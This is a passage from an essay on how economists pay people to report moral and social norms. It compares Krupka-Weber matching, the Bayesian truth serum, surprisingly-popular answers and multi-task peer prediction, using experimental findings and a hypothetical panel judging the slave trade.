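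Raters are guessing at one another's answers, so the share who choose a rating may differ from the share who hold that opinion. When A gave away all $10, 43% of raters chose "very appropriate" and 26% chose "very inappropriate". Krupka and Weber suggest that people may find excessive generosity improper, like a present that is too expensive. The raters may disagree about generosity, or they may agree about it but have guessed differently about how others would rate it. Counting the ratings that didn't earn the payment therefore doesn't show how many people reject a norm.

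Raters might also match one another by predicting what dictators do. Krupka and Weber reply that the ratings would then imply that nearly everyone expects an equal split, which is far from how people behave. This is a good reason to think the ratings reflect what people approve of rather than what they usually do, at least in this game.

### Changing the group to be matched

If the payment draws out a group's norm, the answers should change when the payer names a different group. Krupka, Weber and colleagues tested this in *When in Rome* (2022) with students at an American business school, using two customs that vary between countries, tipping and punctuality. They analysed the answers of 155 students, 109 born in the United States and 46 elsewhere. Each student rated seven possible tips on a $10 lunch three times. In the first two rounds, they tried to match either another student at the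 university or another participant born in the same country, in random order. In the third, they gave their own opinion, without payment for matching. They did the same for arriving early or late to a meeting in the library.

The researchers used the tip each student rated most appropriate, averaging any ties. When matching a fellow student, the foreign-born students put the most appropriate tip at 16.6% of the bill on average. The 42 from countries with lower tips than the United States put it about three percentage points lower when matching someone from their own country. Their answers also had a correlation of 0.40 with the tipping customs listed in travel guides. For punctuality, the differences were mostly in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and the correlation with known customs was only 0.15.

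The students born abroad personally thought the right tip was 15.6%, one percentage point less than they reported when paid to match their fellow students. The American-born students' personal opinions did not differ significantly from their matched ratings. The payment therefore mainly changed the answers of people whose own custom differed from the local one.

Krupka and colleagues drew only one participant to be paid for matching, at up to $1 for each of 28 ratings. Most students can't have expected to gain anything, yet they changed their answers when the target changed. Being told whom to match may have mattered more than the prospect of payment.

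If the London payer asked dissenters to match other critics of the slave trade, he would pay them for saying "wrong". But he would also pay a critic who privately doubted abolition for saying the same, so choosing a friendlier group would not ensure that he paid people for honesty.

### When private and social norms differ

Tipping customs are a mild case of disagreement. Bašić and Verrina (2020) studied disagreement directly in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*. They define a *personal norm* as what someone considers moral or correct, whatever others think. One of their examples is a person who supports equal rights in a society that openly discriminates against minorities. People may get such views from their parents, another country, information that others lack, or their own moral reasoning.

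Bašić and Verrina asked participants online to rate every option in four games, once according to society's opinion and once according to their own, in random order. The games were the dictator game, a dictator game with a tax, the ultimatum game (in which the other player can reject an offer, leaving both with nothing) and a game in which a third party can punish unfair players. About four weeks later the same people came to a laboratory in Cologne and played all four for money. Nobody had told them beforehand that they would play the games.

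The two sets of ratings were correlated, but in every game many people's personal ratings differed from the ones they gave for society. Both sets helped predict what people did in the laboratory, and a model that included both usually predicted better than a model with only one. When a model with one norm did as well, that norm was nearly always the personal one. Bašić and Verrina found the same pattern of differences when they asked a new group of people in Bonn about the same games, seven other games and some everyday economic situations.

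In one treatment, other people observed participants' choices. Participants gave more weight to social norms in two of the four games, and in the four games taken together, but no less weight to their personal norms. This suggests that pressure to conform adds a motive without removing the private one. Paying people to match others' ratings could likewise change what someone with a minority moral view reports while leaving her conviction and some of her conduct unchanged.

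When people give personal ratings, they may call whatever they want to do appropriate. Bašić and Verrina checked for this and found that participants often chose options that should have been among their least preferred if the ratings only reflected their preferences. Personal norms still helped to predict those choices.

### Other things to agree on

People paid to match can agree on anything that stands out, as players in the Halloween experiment did by settling on the more common sweet. In *The coordinating power of social norms*, Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2022) tested whether something similar distorts the Krupka-Weber ratings. In two series of experiments with more than 3,000 American workers on Mechanical Turk, they attached eye-catching symbols, such as smileys and geometric shapes, to the labels on the rating scale. A worker could then ignore the norm and pick the rating with the most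 conspicuous symbol, hoping that others would too.

The symbols mostly did not change the workers' ratings, especially where people had clear expectations about proper conduct. Where no clear norm existed, the symbols could shift ratings, but they did not produce unanimity, and ratings of excessive generosity stayed scattered. Because Fallucchi and Nosenzo ran dozens of comparisons, they also calculated the smallest distortion their tests could reliably detect. On the strictest calculation, this was an effect size of 0.37 in the first series and 0.26 in the second, so the tests could have missed modest distortions.

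In *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026) tried a subtler cue. They described a doctor who ignores a beggar after reading an article that called doing so "very socially appropriate", the exact wording of one of the ratings. About half of the 1,105 British participants could earn £1 for matching the most common rating. Their average rating was 0.288, against 0.279 for those not paid for matching, a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. Payment therefore did not make people more likely to follow the cue. But everyone read about the article, so the experiment cannot show whether the cue influenced both groups equally.

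This evidence is reassuring for economists who want to measure norms, but less so for anyone paying for considered judgments. When a norm is clear, raters follow it over other cues because it is the easiest thing to agree on. Their ratings will therefore reliably repeat the settled view on settled questions, while irrelevant cues may influence them on contested ones.

### Paid and unpaid answers

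Several experiments have found that people give similar ratings whether or not they are paid to match others, which is evidence that payment doesn't push them towards the conventional answer. In *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, König-Kersting (2024) had 1,228 Americans on Mechanical Turk rate the options in the standard dictator game under one of six sets of instructions. He noticed a conflict in the original instructions, which ask people to rate an action as *they* believe it to be but pay them for giving the most common answer. In the four paid versions, he left this conflict as it was, reminded people of the payment at every rating, never reminded them, or asked directly what most people think. In the two unpaid versions, he asked people for their own view or for what they thought most participants would say.

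Average ratings in the unpaid versions did not differ significantly from those in any paid version. Among the paid versions, asking outright changed the ratings of gifts of $0 to $3 in the first of his two experiments but not in the second. The change also disappeared when he included only people who had understood how they would be paid.

König-Kersting warns against concluding that payment never matters. In the dictator game, most people's own view is close to the norm, so people usually give the same answer whether they report their own view or society's. A method that rewarded pure conformity would therefore give the same result in this game as one that drew out every private conviction. Researchers could distinguish the two methods only by asking a question on which many people privately reject the norm.

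His experiments may have missed a difference for two further reasons. In the first experiment, only 52% of participants could say afterwards whether they had been asked for their own view or for most people's, and only 44% knew what their payment depended on. Making people answer these questions correctly before they began raised both figures to 69%, but the ratings stayed the same. The average ratings also ranged only from −0.10 to 0.56, while other studies typically report −0.80 to 0.90. König-Kersting suspects this was because he showed the options one at a time in random order. With ratings so close together, a small effect of payment would be hard to see.

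Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, used the standard and bully versions with 751 participants chosen to represent the American population. They compared paid and unpaid Krupka-Weber ratings with three alternatives. Some participants gave their own assessment of how socially appropriate each option was, and others guessed the most common of those assessments, with or without payment. Every method showed that people disapprove more of taking than of failing to give, and payment made no significant difference.

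However, the gap between ratings of taking and giving was widest among people who gave their own assessment and narrowest under the Krupka-Weber method. People's own assessments also best predicted what dictators had done in Krupka and Weber's experiment. Huffman and colleagues suggest that guessing what others will guess makes people unsure of their answers, which blurs real differences between situations. Confusion may also contribute, since about half of the people using the Krupka-Weber method misunderstood the task at first.

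Payment removed a self-serving bias in moral ratings in an experiment by Fallucchi and colleagues. The 2,512 participants typed out ten strings of letters and numbers, then learned whether they had done better or worse than someone else. The researchers asked them how appropriate it would be to give a 50p bonus to the better performer, and told them to match the most common rating. Without payment for matching, people who would have lost the bonus rated this rule at 0.63 on average and people who would have won it rated it at 0.71, a gap of 0.165 standard deviations. When a match earned £1, both groups averaged 0.67.

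The paid and unpaid groups came from separate rounds of recruitment, so something other than payment could have differed between them. The bias was also almost zero in the first unpaid round of 484 people, and the result comes mainly from a second round of 1,020. Still, the drop in bias was statistically significant when the researchers combined all the rounds, and they cite another experiment in which people's personal views about redistribution were self-serving but their paid Krupka-Weber ratings were not.

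The payment appeared to help meet Rawls's condition that a judge should have nothing to gain from her verdict, but it did so by giving people a larger stake in matching others' ratings, since a match was worth twice the bonus. A participant who opposed performance pay because she would lose money by it had a reason to drop her objection, but so did one who opposed it on principle. The experiment cannot show that payment removes bias without also affecting people's convictions, and the way the payment works gives no reason to expect this.

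### Asking for opinions and paying for predictions

Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao proposed a method in 2009 that measures private views separately from norms. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to measure norms, describes its two steps. First, participants read about a dictator game and say yes or no to whether they believe the dictator should split the money roughly equally. They earn nothing for this answer. Then they guess how many of the others said yes, and earn money if they are right. Later researchers have asked about more than one action and, in one case, used a four-point scale.

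The payment here rewards guessing what others said they think, unlike the payment for a Krupka-Weber rating. The difference matters when people misjudge one another's opinions, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Bašić and Verrina give the example of racial segregation in the United States, which many people privately opposed while wrongly believing that others supported it.

Suppose that sixty members of a London panel of a hundred privately judge the slave trade wrong, but each member thinks that only thirty do. Under the Krupka-Weber method, all hundred would say "permissible" and all would be paid. Under the two-step method, if they answered the first question honestly, the payer would count sixty who think the trade wrong. In answer to the second question, members would guess about thirty, so he could see that they had underestimated how many of them think it wrong.

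The dissenters in this example lose no money by stating their view, so of these methods, the first step best suits a payer who wants people's moral views. But it doesn't reward careful or truthful answers either, and respondents may give the answer that makes them look good, which researchers call *social desirability bias*. This bias is most likely on sensitive subjects, which include many moral ones. It can also affect the second step, because participants who suspect that others were too embarrassed to be frank will predict the less frank answers and be paid for doing so.

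How serious the problem is in practice remains uncertain. Charness and colleagues cite an experiment designed to detect the bias, which found a fairly small, statistically insignificant effect. They think the bias is a threat mainly when people know they can gain by misreporting and are shrewd enough to realise that others can too. Fallucchi and colleagues looked for a related bias by showing 1,497 men a photograph of either a male or a female researcher before asking them to rate behaviour such as sexism at work. The men were asked to match other men's ratings, without payment, and gave almost the same ratings whichever photograph they saw. But Fallucchi and colleagues advise against the two-step method when participants are judging actions they could have taken themselves earlier in the experiment, since the unpaid first answers may then be self-serving.

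A yes-or-no question about a single action can also suggest a norm where none exists. Even if all the available actions are morally neutral, participants still have to predict how many people will answer yes, and a researcher may mistake that prediction for a shared standard. Charness and colleagues recommend the two-step method when a researcher already has a particular norm in mind, but not for finding out which norms exist.

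Their review, which Krupka co-wrote, concludes that matching methods are the most widely used and tested, and that they work especially well where one norm dominates. In newer methods, people estimate how opinions are spread across the whole group, so researchers can see how uncertain people are about the norm. That would help with contested moral questions, where the most common answer doesn't show how much people disagree. But participants can estimate how many people disagree without forming an opinion of their own.

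### Private views and considered judgments

Even the unpaid answers in these experiments are not considered judgments in Rawls's sense. König-Kersting's participants took about six minutes in all, and those who rated the beggar case and two other cases took about five. None of the experiments gave people opposing arguments or asked them to rate the same act again after more thought. Most of the cases were hypothetical, and in 1951 Rawls ruled out judgments about hypothetical cases. Bašić and Verrina's personal norms are convictions, but on their account people can acquire convictions by absorbing the norms around them.

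Comparing paid and unpaid answers does not by itself show how much thought went into a participant's own view. When her view of the dictator game matches the norm, she may have thought about fairness and agreed with her society, or she may never have questioned the norm. When the two differ, her private view is not necessarily the more thoughtful one. The foreign-born students' own view of a proper tip lay, on average, between the custom of their home countries and that of their university. They may have weighed the two customs, or they may have been getting used to American restaurants. They also gave their own view last, after rating the tips twice with other people's opinions in mind.

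In Bašić and Verrina's study, the ratings people gave online still helped to predict how they treated strangers four weeks later, which is some evidence that private views are more than passing impressions. But this shows only that the views lasted and affected conduct, which could also be true of a prejudice held since childhood and never examined.

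## Paying for answers that are more common than predicted

In Bicchieri and Xiao's two-step method, people earn money for predicting what others think but nothing for stating their own opinion. In 2004, MIT professor Drazen Prelec published the *Bayesian truth serum*, a rule that also pays people for their opinions, using the predictions to set the payment. Each person answers a question and predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. She earns more when her answer is more common than the group predicted. An answer can be rare and still be more common than predicted, so a moral dissenter may earn more than the people who outnumber her.

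### How the serum scores an answer

Each person receives an information score for her answer and a prediction score for her forecast. The information score is

ln (actual share of the answer / geometric mean of its predicted shares)

The payer finds the geometric mean of n predictions by multiplying them together and taking the nth root. Predictions of 10% and 40% have a geometric mean of 20% and an ordinary average of 25%. An answer scores above zero if the share of people who give it is higher than the geometric mean of the group's predictions, and below zero if it is lower.

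For the prediction score, the payer takes each possible answer in turn, works out

actual share × ln (her predicted share / actual share)

and adds up the results. A perfect forecast scores zero and any other forecast scores less. The payer can multiply this score by a constant to make forecasts count for more or less. If he gives the two scores equal weight, the whole group's gains and losses add up to zero.

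Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, use a survey question about whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions to explain why honesty pays. Someone who has done so takes her own conduct as a sign that exaggerating is fairly common, while people who never have think it rarer. If she knows this, she will expect their lower guesses to make the group's average prediction too low, and so expect "yes" to be more common than predicted. Someone who has never exaggerated expects the same of "no" for the same reason, and neither has to believe that she is in the majority.

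The payer does not need to know beforehand what people believe, an advantage over the original peer-prediction method. But the proof still assumes that respondents have a common prior, update it by Bayes' rule on the basis of their own answer, and are so numerous that no single answer noticeably changes the shares. It also assumes that everyone else is honest. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets these assumptions exactly. For example, the assumptions imply that people who give the same answer will make the same prediction, but in practice their predictions vary a good deal. Few people can also have had a "prior" belief about a matter before forming any view of their own.

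The evidence is better for the weaker claim that people treat their own views as a clue to other people's. In a 1977 experiment, students who agreed to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent" gave higher estimates of how many others would do it than students who refused. Psychologists first saw this as an egocentric mistake, but Robyn Dawes later argued that it was a sensible inference from a sample of one.

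### The London panel again

On the London panel, the payer would ask each member to give her verdict on the slave trade and predict what percentage of the panel will say "wrong". Honest dissenters predict 33.3%, and honest members who accept the trade predict 28.6%. The scores depend on the actual number of dissenters.

| | Case against the trade is strong | Case against the trade is weak |
|---|---|---|
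| Share saying "wrong" | 40% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of predictions for "wrong" | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| Information score for "wrong" | +0.27 | −0.39 |
| Information score for "permissible" | −0.15 | +0.13 |

A dissenter thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the case is strong. She expects +0.054 for saying "wrong" and −0.055 for saying "permissible". A member who accepts the trade expects +0.010 for saying "permissible" and −0.104 for saying "wrong". Each expects to gain about 0.11 by answering honestly, whereas a dissenter gained only 0.005 under the logarithmic version of peer prediction.

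The serum also pays no extra for unanimity. If all the members say "permissible" and predict that everyone will, each earns ln(1/1) = 0. An honest panel also averages zero when the two scores have equal weight. If the case is strong, for example, the forty dissenters on a panel of a hundred gain 10.6 between them and the other sixty lose 10.6. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that the serum has equilibria besides honesty, but the panel as a whole cannot raise its pay by settling on one of them.

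Dissenters may also be less affected by one another's silence under the serum. Under peer prediction, a dissenter did better to deny her verdict if she suspected that more than about 7% of the others would deny theirs. The threshold under the serum is about the same if she alone suspects this. But members predict what others will say, so if they all expect half of the dissenters to keep quiet, the predictions for "wrong" halve along with its actual share. The score for "wrong" then stays at +0.27 when the case is strong, and a dissenter who speaks up loses nothing because others keep quiet.

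### Underestimated minorities

The payment depends on the gap between the actual and the predicted share, which need not be related to whether the answer is right. Suppose every panel member knows from a reliable count that 30% of Londoners think the trade wrong. Everyone predicts 30%, the share turns out to be 30%, and "wrong" earns ln(0.30/0.30) = 0. "Permissible" also earns 0, so a dissenter has no financial reason to be honest when the share of dissenters is common knowledge.

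Members of a minority score worse when the panel overestimates its size. If a few pamphleteers lead the panel to predict that 40% will say "wrong" and only 30% do, the dissenters score ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29, while members who accept the trade score +0.15. Campaigning for an unpopular moral view can therefore cost its supporters money, even though it may be the best way to win people over. The serum also rewards people for cruel views held in secret, just as it does for conscientious ones. In a society that has abolished slavery, if 10% of people still privately defend it and everyone predicts 5%, the defenders score ln(0.10/0.05) = +0.69.

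People can also profit from knowing public opinion better than others do. For example, a printer who accepts the slave trade may notice that he sells many abolitionist tracts. He expects 40% of the panel to say "wrong" and thinks that the others will predict 30%, so he expects to earn 0.29 by saying "wrong" and to lose 0.15 by giving his real verdict. His beliefs violate the common-prior assumption, as do those of anyone who thinks she has better information than others about public opinion.

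The serum suits questions on which people badly misjudge one another's views. In a 2020 study by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, most of the young married men surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women's working outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. Suppose, for illustration, that 85% of the men support it and that the geometric mean of their predictions is 60%. Supporters would then score ln(0.85/0.60) = +0.35 and opponents ln(0.15/0.40) = −0.98.

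But a supporter would not know this when he answered. If he predicts 63% and thinks the average prediction is 60%, he expects to earn only about 0.05 for saying what he thinks. That may not outweigh the risk that a neighbour finds out. The reward would also disappear once the researchers published their result, because the next group of men would predict 85%.

The Noisy Channel's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (2010) connects the serum with this kind of misjudgment. When people misread one another, a market on collective opinion can give a result that differs from what they collectively think, even if they all follow the best strategy available. The post discusses Prelec's rule as a way to bring in their own opinions. The serum does this better than output agreement, which would have paid the Saudi men for guessing what their neighbours would say. But the serum would still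 collect only private opinions, and a man may have supported women's employment for years without thinking hard about it.

### Surprisingly popular answers

In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a related method in *Nature* that aims to find the right answer to a question instead of paying people for honesty. The payer collects the same answers and predictions and picks the *surprisingly popular answer*, the one whose actual share exceeds its predicted share.

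Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known. In an example with invented numbers, 60% of people say yes and predict that 90% will agree. The other 40% correctly say no, but predict that 70% will say yes because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction for "no" is 18% and its actual share is 40%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, even though most people said yes.

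On the London panel, the method picks "wrong" when the case against the trade is strong, because 40% of panelists give that answer and the average prediction is 30.5%. When the case is weak, 20% give it and the average prediction is 29.5%, so the method picks "permissible". This is the best result of any rule so far for a minority view that turns out to be right, since the payer would adopt the view while 60% of panelists still rejected it. However, the payer has to accept the example's assumption that dissent is more common when the case for it is stronger. Armstrong questions that assumption for moral truths when people do not already share criteria for judging them.

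According to MIT's research page *Bayesian Truth Serum*, people's predictions show what they know about other people's knowledge. The researchers have applied the serum to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. The method can be checked in chess, where a position can be analysed, and in medicine, where a diagnosis may be confirmed later. Artistic judgments are closer to moral ones because nobody can look up the answer.

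### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson commented on the method in *Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He mentions the morality of abortion and the existence of God among the questions it could be used for, since nobody ever has to learn the true answer. He objects that the method works only if "learning the truth" is the easiest way for people to coordinate their answers.

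People who are paid for predicting the distribution of answers benefit when the answers are easy to predict. In a single survey with small rewards, where people cannot talk to each other, trying to work out the right answer may be the easiest way to make answers predictable. But even then, Hanson argues, they should report what most sources say. If a few people know from the detailed legal history that a state's rightful capital is not the city usually named, they still do best to name the usual city. In a survey repeated every day, people could repeat yesterday's answer. Any group that can arrange its answers in advance does better still.

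A secret pact on the London panel shows how this could happen. Suppose the case against the trade is weak, so only twenty of the hundred members honestly think it wrong. Twenty members who accept the trade agree to say "wrong" and to predict that 40% will say so, which is now correct. The rest make their usual predictions, and "wrong" scores +0.24. The twenty in the pact would have earned +0.13 by honestly saying "permissible". They gain at the expense of members who did not know about the pact, and the payer concludes that the case against the trade is strong.

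A reader replied under the post that a mistaken majority answer would be the most common but not the surprisingly popular one, because the majority would not expect many people to give the minority answer. This is a good reply when people answer honestly, and the Pennsylvania example supports it, but it does not address coordination, which was Hanson's main worry. The serum does weaken his argument in one respect, because it pays nothing extra for joining a majority whose size everyone predicted. If a whole panel coordinates on the conventional answer, that answer is not surprisingly popular, and the payer gets no result instead of a misleading one.

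The same reader quoted a harder case, from a discussion on the forum LessWrong, about whether homeopathy cures cancer. Believers know that most people disagree with them, while the majority may not know how many believers there are. Suppose 15% of people say homeopathy cures cancer and correctly predict that share, while everyone else predicts 5%. The average prediction is then 6.5%, so the false answer is surprisingly popular.

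The believers in homeopathy, the people who know about Harrisburg and the London dissenters all understand the usual view better than its holders understand them. The same is often true of moral dissenters, who have generally grown up with the view they reject. The method therefore tends to favour dissent that most people have not noticed, and it cannot distinguish a view that reflection would support from one that persists because its holders meet few critics.

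Hanson suggests making coordination harder by putting people in isolated rooms, asking them at random times to answer quickly, and wording the questions in unusual ways. Isolation would suit a payer who wants considered judgments, but demanding quick answers would not, because someone with a minute to answer is likely to fall back on the conventional view. For contrarian truths, Hanson recommends something closer to prediction markets, but a market on whether abortion is wrong would have no event on which to settle its contracts. Traders could bet on the result of a poll in fifty years, but they would then be forecasting the conventional view of the time.

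### Small groups

The original Bayesian Truth Serum can fail when few people take part. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three buyers of a product that has a 70% chance of being good. Buyers are satisfied 80% of the time if it is good and 10% of the time if it is not. If the other two buyers tell the truth, a satisfied buyer expects a total score of −0.450 for telling the truth and +0.298 for saying that she was dissatisfied. With the same probabilities and a very large group, honesty is best again. The number of people needed for this depends on their prior beliefs, which the payer does not know.

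Their robust version works for any group of three or more, but only for questions with two possible answers. Each member again gives a verdict and a prediction. The payer takes a second member's prediction of the share who will say "wrong" and moves it up if the first member said "wrong" and down if she said "permissible". The move is the same size either way, and as large as it can be without either direction passing 0% or 100%. He then scores the adjusted prediction against a third member's verdict, using a quadratic scoring rule, which pays between 0 and 1, with higher scores for forecasts closer to the truth. The first member also earns a score on the same scale for her own prediction.

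For the London panel, suppose the second member accepts the trade and predicts 28.6%. If the first member says "wrong", the payer scores a forecast of 57.1%, and if she says "permissible", he scores a forecast of 0%. A dissenter thinks the true chance is 32%, so both forecasts are poor, but 57.1% is closer. Averaged over the predictions the second member might make, a dissenter expects a score of 0.705 for honesty and 0.667 for denying her verdict. A member who accepts the trade expects 0.714 for honesty and 0.698 for denying hers.

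However, the robust version loses one of the original's advantages. If all the members say "permissible" and predict that nobody will say "wrong", each is paid the maximum of 2, while members of an honest panel average about 1.50. No member gains by deviating alone, so the highest-paying outcome is again one from which the payer learns nothing.

### Asking before and after reflection

Both versions of the serum still assume a common prior. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes drop that assumption by asking each person for a prediction twice, as a shop could ask buyers before and after their camera arrives. Each person's second prediction is compared only with her own first one. A shipowner's daughter who starts at 20% and a friend of the abolitionists who starts at 40% can both take part, whereas under the earlier rules their different starting points gave them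 reasons to misreport.

Witkowski and Parkes rule out opinion polls because people already hold their opinions, but a person who has not yet thought about a moral question has no considered judgment about it. If the signal is the verdict she reaches by reflecting, the payer can ask for one prediction before she reflects and another afterwards. Witkowski and Parkes suggest something similar for academic peer review, where a reviewer gives one prediction after seeing a paper's title and abstract and another after reading all of it. In London, the payer could take the first prediction, hand over ships' records and arguments from both sides, allow a week, and then take the second.

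The two estimates would have to be about what other members conclude after a week of reading. In the basic method the payer never asks for a verdict, but records "wrong" if a member's estimate for that answer has gone up and "permissible" if it has gone down. This works in theory because a person learns only her own signal between the two estimates. Over a week of reflection she would learn more than that. She might find an argument against the trade that does not persuade her but that she expects to persuade most of her neighbours. Her estimate would go up, and the payer would record "wrong" even though she still thinks the trade is permissible. Another member might come to reject the trade on religious grounds that she thinks nobody else will share, and her estimate might not change.

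Witkowski and Parkes have another version in which the second report is the verdict. The payer shifts the member's first estimate up or down by a fixed amount, depending on her verdict, and scores the shifted estimate against another member's verdict. This gives the payer the verdict directly, but the member with the persuasive argument earns more by saying "wrong", since that moves the forecast towards what she now expects of others. The payer also has to keep the shift small enough to work for the people whose own verdicts tell them least about other people's. For the London panel, it could be no more than about five percentage points in the simplest form of the method.

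A change in the estimate would also be hard to interpret. A member who expects reflection to turn people against the trade will already have allowed for this in her first estimate, so only the part of her conclusion that surprises her can change the second. If reflection leads everyone to the verdict they all foresaw, the estimates will not change, even if the verdicts are much better reasoned.

The rewards for reflecting would be tiny, too. With the London panel's figures, a member starts with an estimate of 30% and ends at 33.3% or 28.6%. Under the quadratic rule, her improved forecast earns about 0.0005 more on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A member who skipped the week's reflection and repeated her 30% would lose only that much. Witkowski and Parkes suggest that, in practice, a payer might accept two identical estimates from someone and pay her as usual, but not use her as a target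 for other people's predictions.

### Tests on recognition and moral questions

The most convincing tests of the serum are those in which researchers could identify false answers. In their first experiment, Weaver and Prelec showed 133 people 72 names and terms, a third of them made up, from subjects such as philosophy and computing. Participants said whether they recognised each one and predicted how many others would. One group learned that a scoring system invented by an MIT professor rewarded honesty and that the top third of scorers would receive $25. In the control group, a random third received $25. Some people in each group also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

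People in the serum group claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than the controls did, and about as many of the real ones, whether or not they had the ten-cent incentive. They also spent nearly a minute longer on the questionnaire, which suggests they took more care. In another experiment, participants who received the payments without explanation claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. The serum also removed a common bias in judgments about contributing to a public good, which is the result closest to a moral question. However, researchers cannot plant invented items among moral opinions, so in a moral survey they can see whether the serum changes the answers but not whether it makes them more honest.

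Philipp Schoenegger, then at the University of St Andrews, tried the serum on seven questions from experimental philosophy, a field in which researchers survey people about philosophical cases. One asked whether it was permissible to torture a terrorist to learn how to defuse a bomb, and another whether a woman was responsible for a crash when a brain tumour had made her unable to control her rage. In 2021 he reported that the serum had changed the pattern of answers to four of the questions, but not to the ones about torture and responsibility.

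In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen then repeated the test with 706 people in Britain. The study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data. People in the serum group predicted how others would answer each question and could win £1 if they scored in the top third. A control group received a flat fee. To test the bonus and the predictions separately, a third group could win the same bonus for the "quality" of their answers, and a fourth made the same predictions without a bonus.

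The serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the control group's on any of the seven questions. The average difference was 0.087, compared with 0.117 in the original experiment, on a scale where researchers conventionally call 0.1 small. The difference on the torture question was 0.074. On one other question, the result missed the threshold for significance by less than a hundred-thousandth, and the experiment could have missed differences smaller than 0.1. Schoenegger and Verheyen treat the result as a failure to replicate and reserve judgment on whether other researchers should use the serum.

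They also found a weak sign that predicting other people's answers affects one's own. The group that predicted without a bonus differed from the control group on one question, about the nature of truth, though this comparison was not part of the approved plan. Thinking about how others will answer might lead someone to consider views she had ignored, or make her more aware of the conventional answer. Every form of the serum includes this prediction task, so if the effect is real, the payer could be changing the opinions he is trying to measure.

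In the largest of these tests, also a registered report, Neville and Williams (2025, *Does Truth Pay?*) asked 877 people in six English-speaking countries how far they agreed with ten statements on sensitive subjects, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." One group received only a flat fee. The other two had the serum and could win up to £1 in bonuses, and one of these received the first half of any winnings midway, to show that the payments were real. The researchers expected the serum to make people more willing to admit to unpopular views, but they found a difference in the opposite direction.

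People on flat pay had an average total of 25.0, on a scale from 10 (least agreement) to 50. The two serum groups averaged 23.1 and 22.9, so they agreed less with the statements, by about a third of a standard deviation. Paying part of the bonus early made no significant difference. Most of the change came from a few statements, including claims that younger people are more productive at work and that doctors spend too much time treating sick older people. Answers about whether men suffer discrimination moved the way the researchers had predicted.

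One explanation is that the serum made people more anxious to look good. Its instructions said that an algorithm would determine how truthful their answers were, and people who feel examined may choose the respectable answer. If so, a method meant to protect dissenters would have pushed them towards the conventional answer. Neville and Williams think the bonus may also have been too small to make up for the discomfort of admitting to such views.

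The researchers raise another possibility, that some of the statements are not unpopular at all. A young and well-educated group may assume that younger people work harder, and someone who disagrees could have stopped to question that assumption. The lower totals would then reflect more considered answers. The timings give this little support, since only one of the serum groups spent longer than the flat-pay group, and only on the first half of the survey. The researchers had assumed that the more someone agreed with an ugly statement, the more honest she was being. That may hold for a person hiding a prejudice, but someone who gives up a prejudice on reflection would also lower the total, and would be scored as less truthful.

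## Many moral questions at once: quick conventional answers against costly reflection

The Bayesian truth serum does not need a payer who knows the common prior, but it requires people to make predictions as well as give answers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes another method that does not need such a payer, in which each person answers several similar questions. The payer in London could ask his panel about press-gangs, debtors' prisons and public hangings as well as the slave trade. He could then estimate how often two members would agree by chance, and pay them only for agreeing more often than that.

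### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, had in mind workers who check web images for offensive content and students who grade one another's work in online courses. Under output agreement, which rewards people for giving the same answer, a worker can call every image clean without looking and still match every colleague who does the same. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore pay two people for agreeing on a question they have both answered, and subtract an estimate of how often they would agree anyway. They estimate this by comparing one person's answer to one question with the other person's answer to a different question.

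*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that can be adapted to moral questions. Anne answers questions A and B, and Ben answers B, C and D. Both answer "wrong" on B, which earns each of them 1. Anne answers "permissible" on A, while Ben answers "permissible" on one of C and D and "wrong" on the other. Her answer on A matches half of his answers on C and D, so the payer subtracts 0.5 and pays each of them 0.5. If both had answered "wrong" to everything, they would still have matched on B, but Anne's answer on A would have matched both of Ben's on C and D, and each would have earned 1 − 1 = 0. People who answer by tossing coins also earn zero on average, because they agree no more often on the same question than on different ones.

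Suppose the payer in London asks about many practices, and the figures for each are the same as for the slave trade. A member who judges a practice wrong expects a third of her peers to agree, and expects 30% of them to say "wrong" about some other practice. She expects to gain 1/3 − 0.30 = 0.033 if she answers honestly and to lose 0.70 − 2/3 = 0.033 if she says "permissible". An honest panel averages 0.02 a question and a unanimous one earns nothing. Under the serum, honest and unanimous panels averaged the same, and under peer prediction the unanimous panel earned more.

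The rule also pays nothing, on average, to a person whose sincere verdict never varies, whatever the other members say. A pacifist who has thought about war for years and judges every war on the payer's list wrong earns no more than someone who ticks "wrong" forty times without reading the questions. The pacifist could earn more by making a few exceptions where her peers are likely to agree with her.

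Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that the equilibrium in which everyone works hard and reports honestly pays each person at least as much as any other equilibrium. The proof assumes that people who make an effort are right more often than not, that people who make no effort do no better than a coin toss, and that the questions look alike until someone starts work on them, as anonymous essays on one topic do.

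With more than two possible answers, the simple version of the rule often fails. When one grader thinks an essay deserves 1 out of 5, another is more likely than usual to give it 1 or 2. Graders can therefore gain by agreeing to report both grades as 1. Shnayder and colleagues looked for this pattern in 325,523 grades students gave one another on 104 questions in 17 online courses. The simple rule's condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. Krupka and Weber's four-point scale would probably have the same problem.

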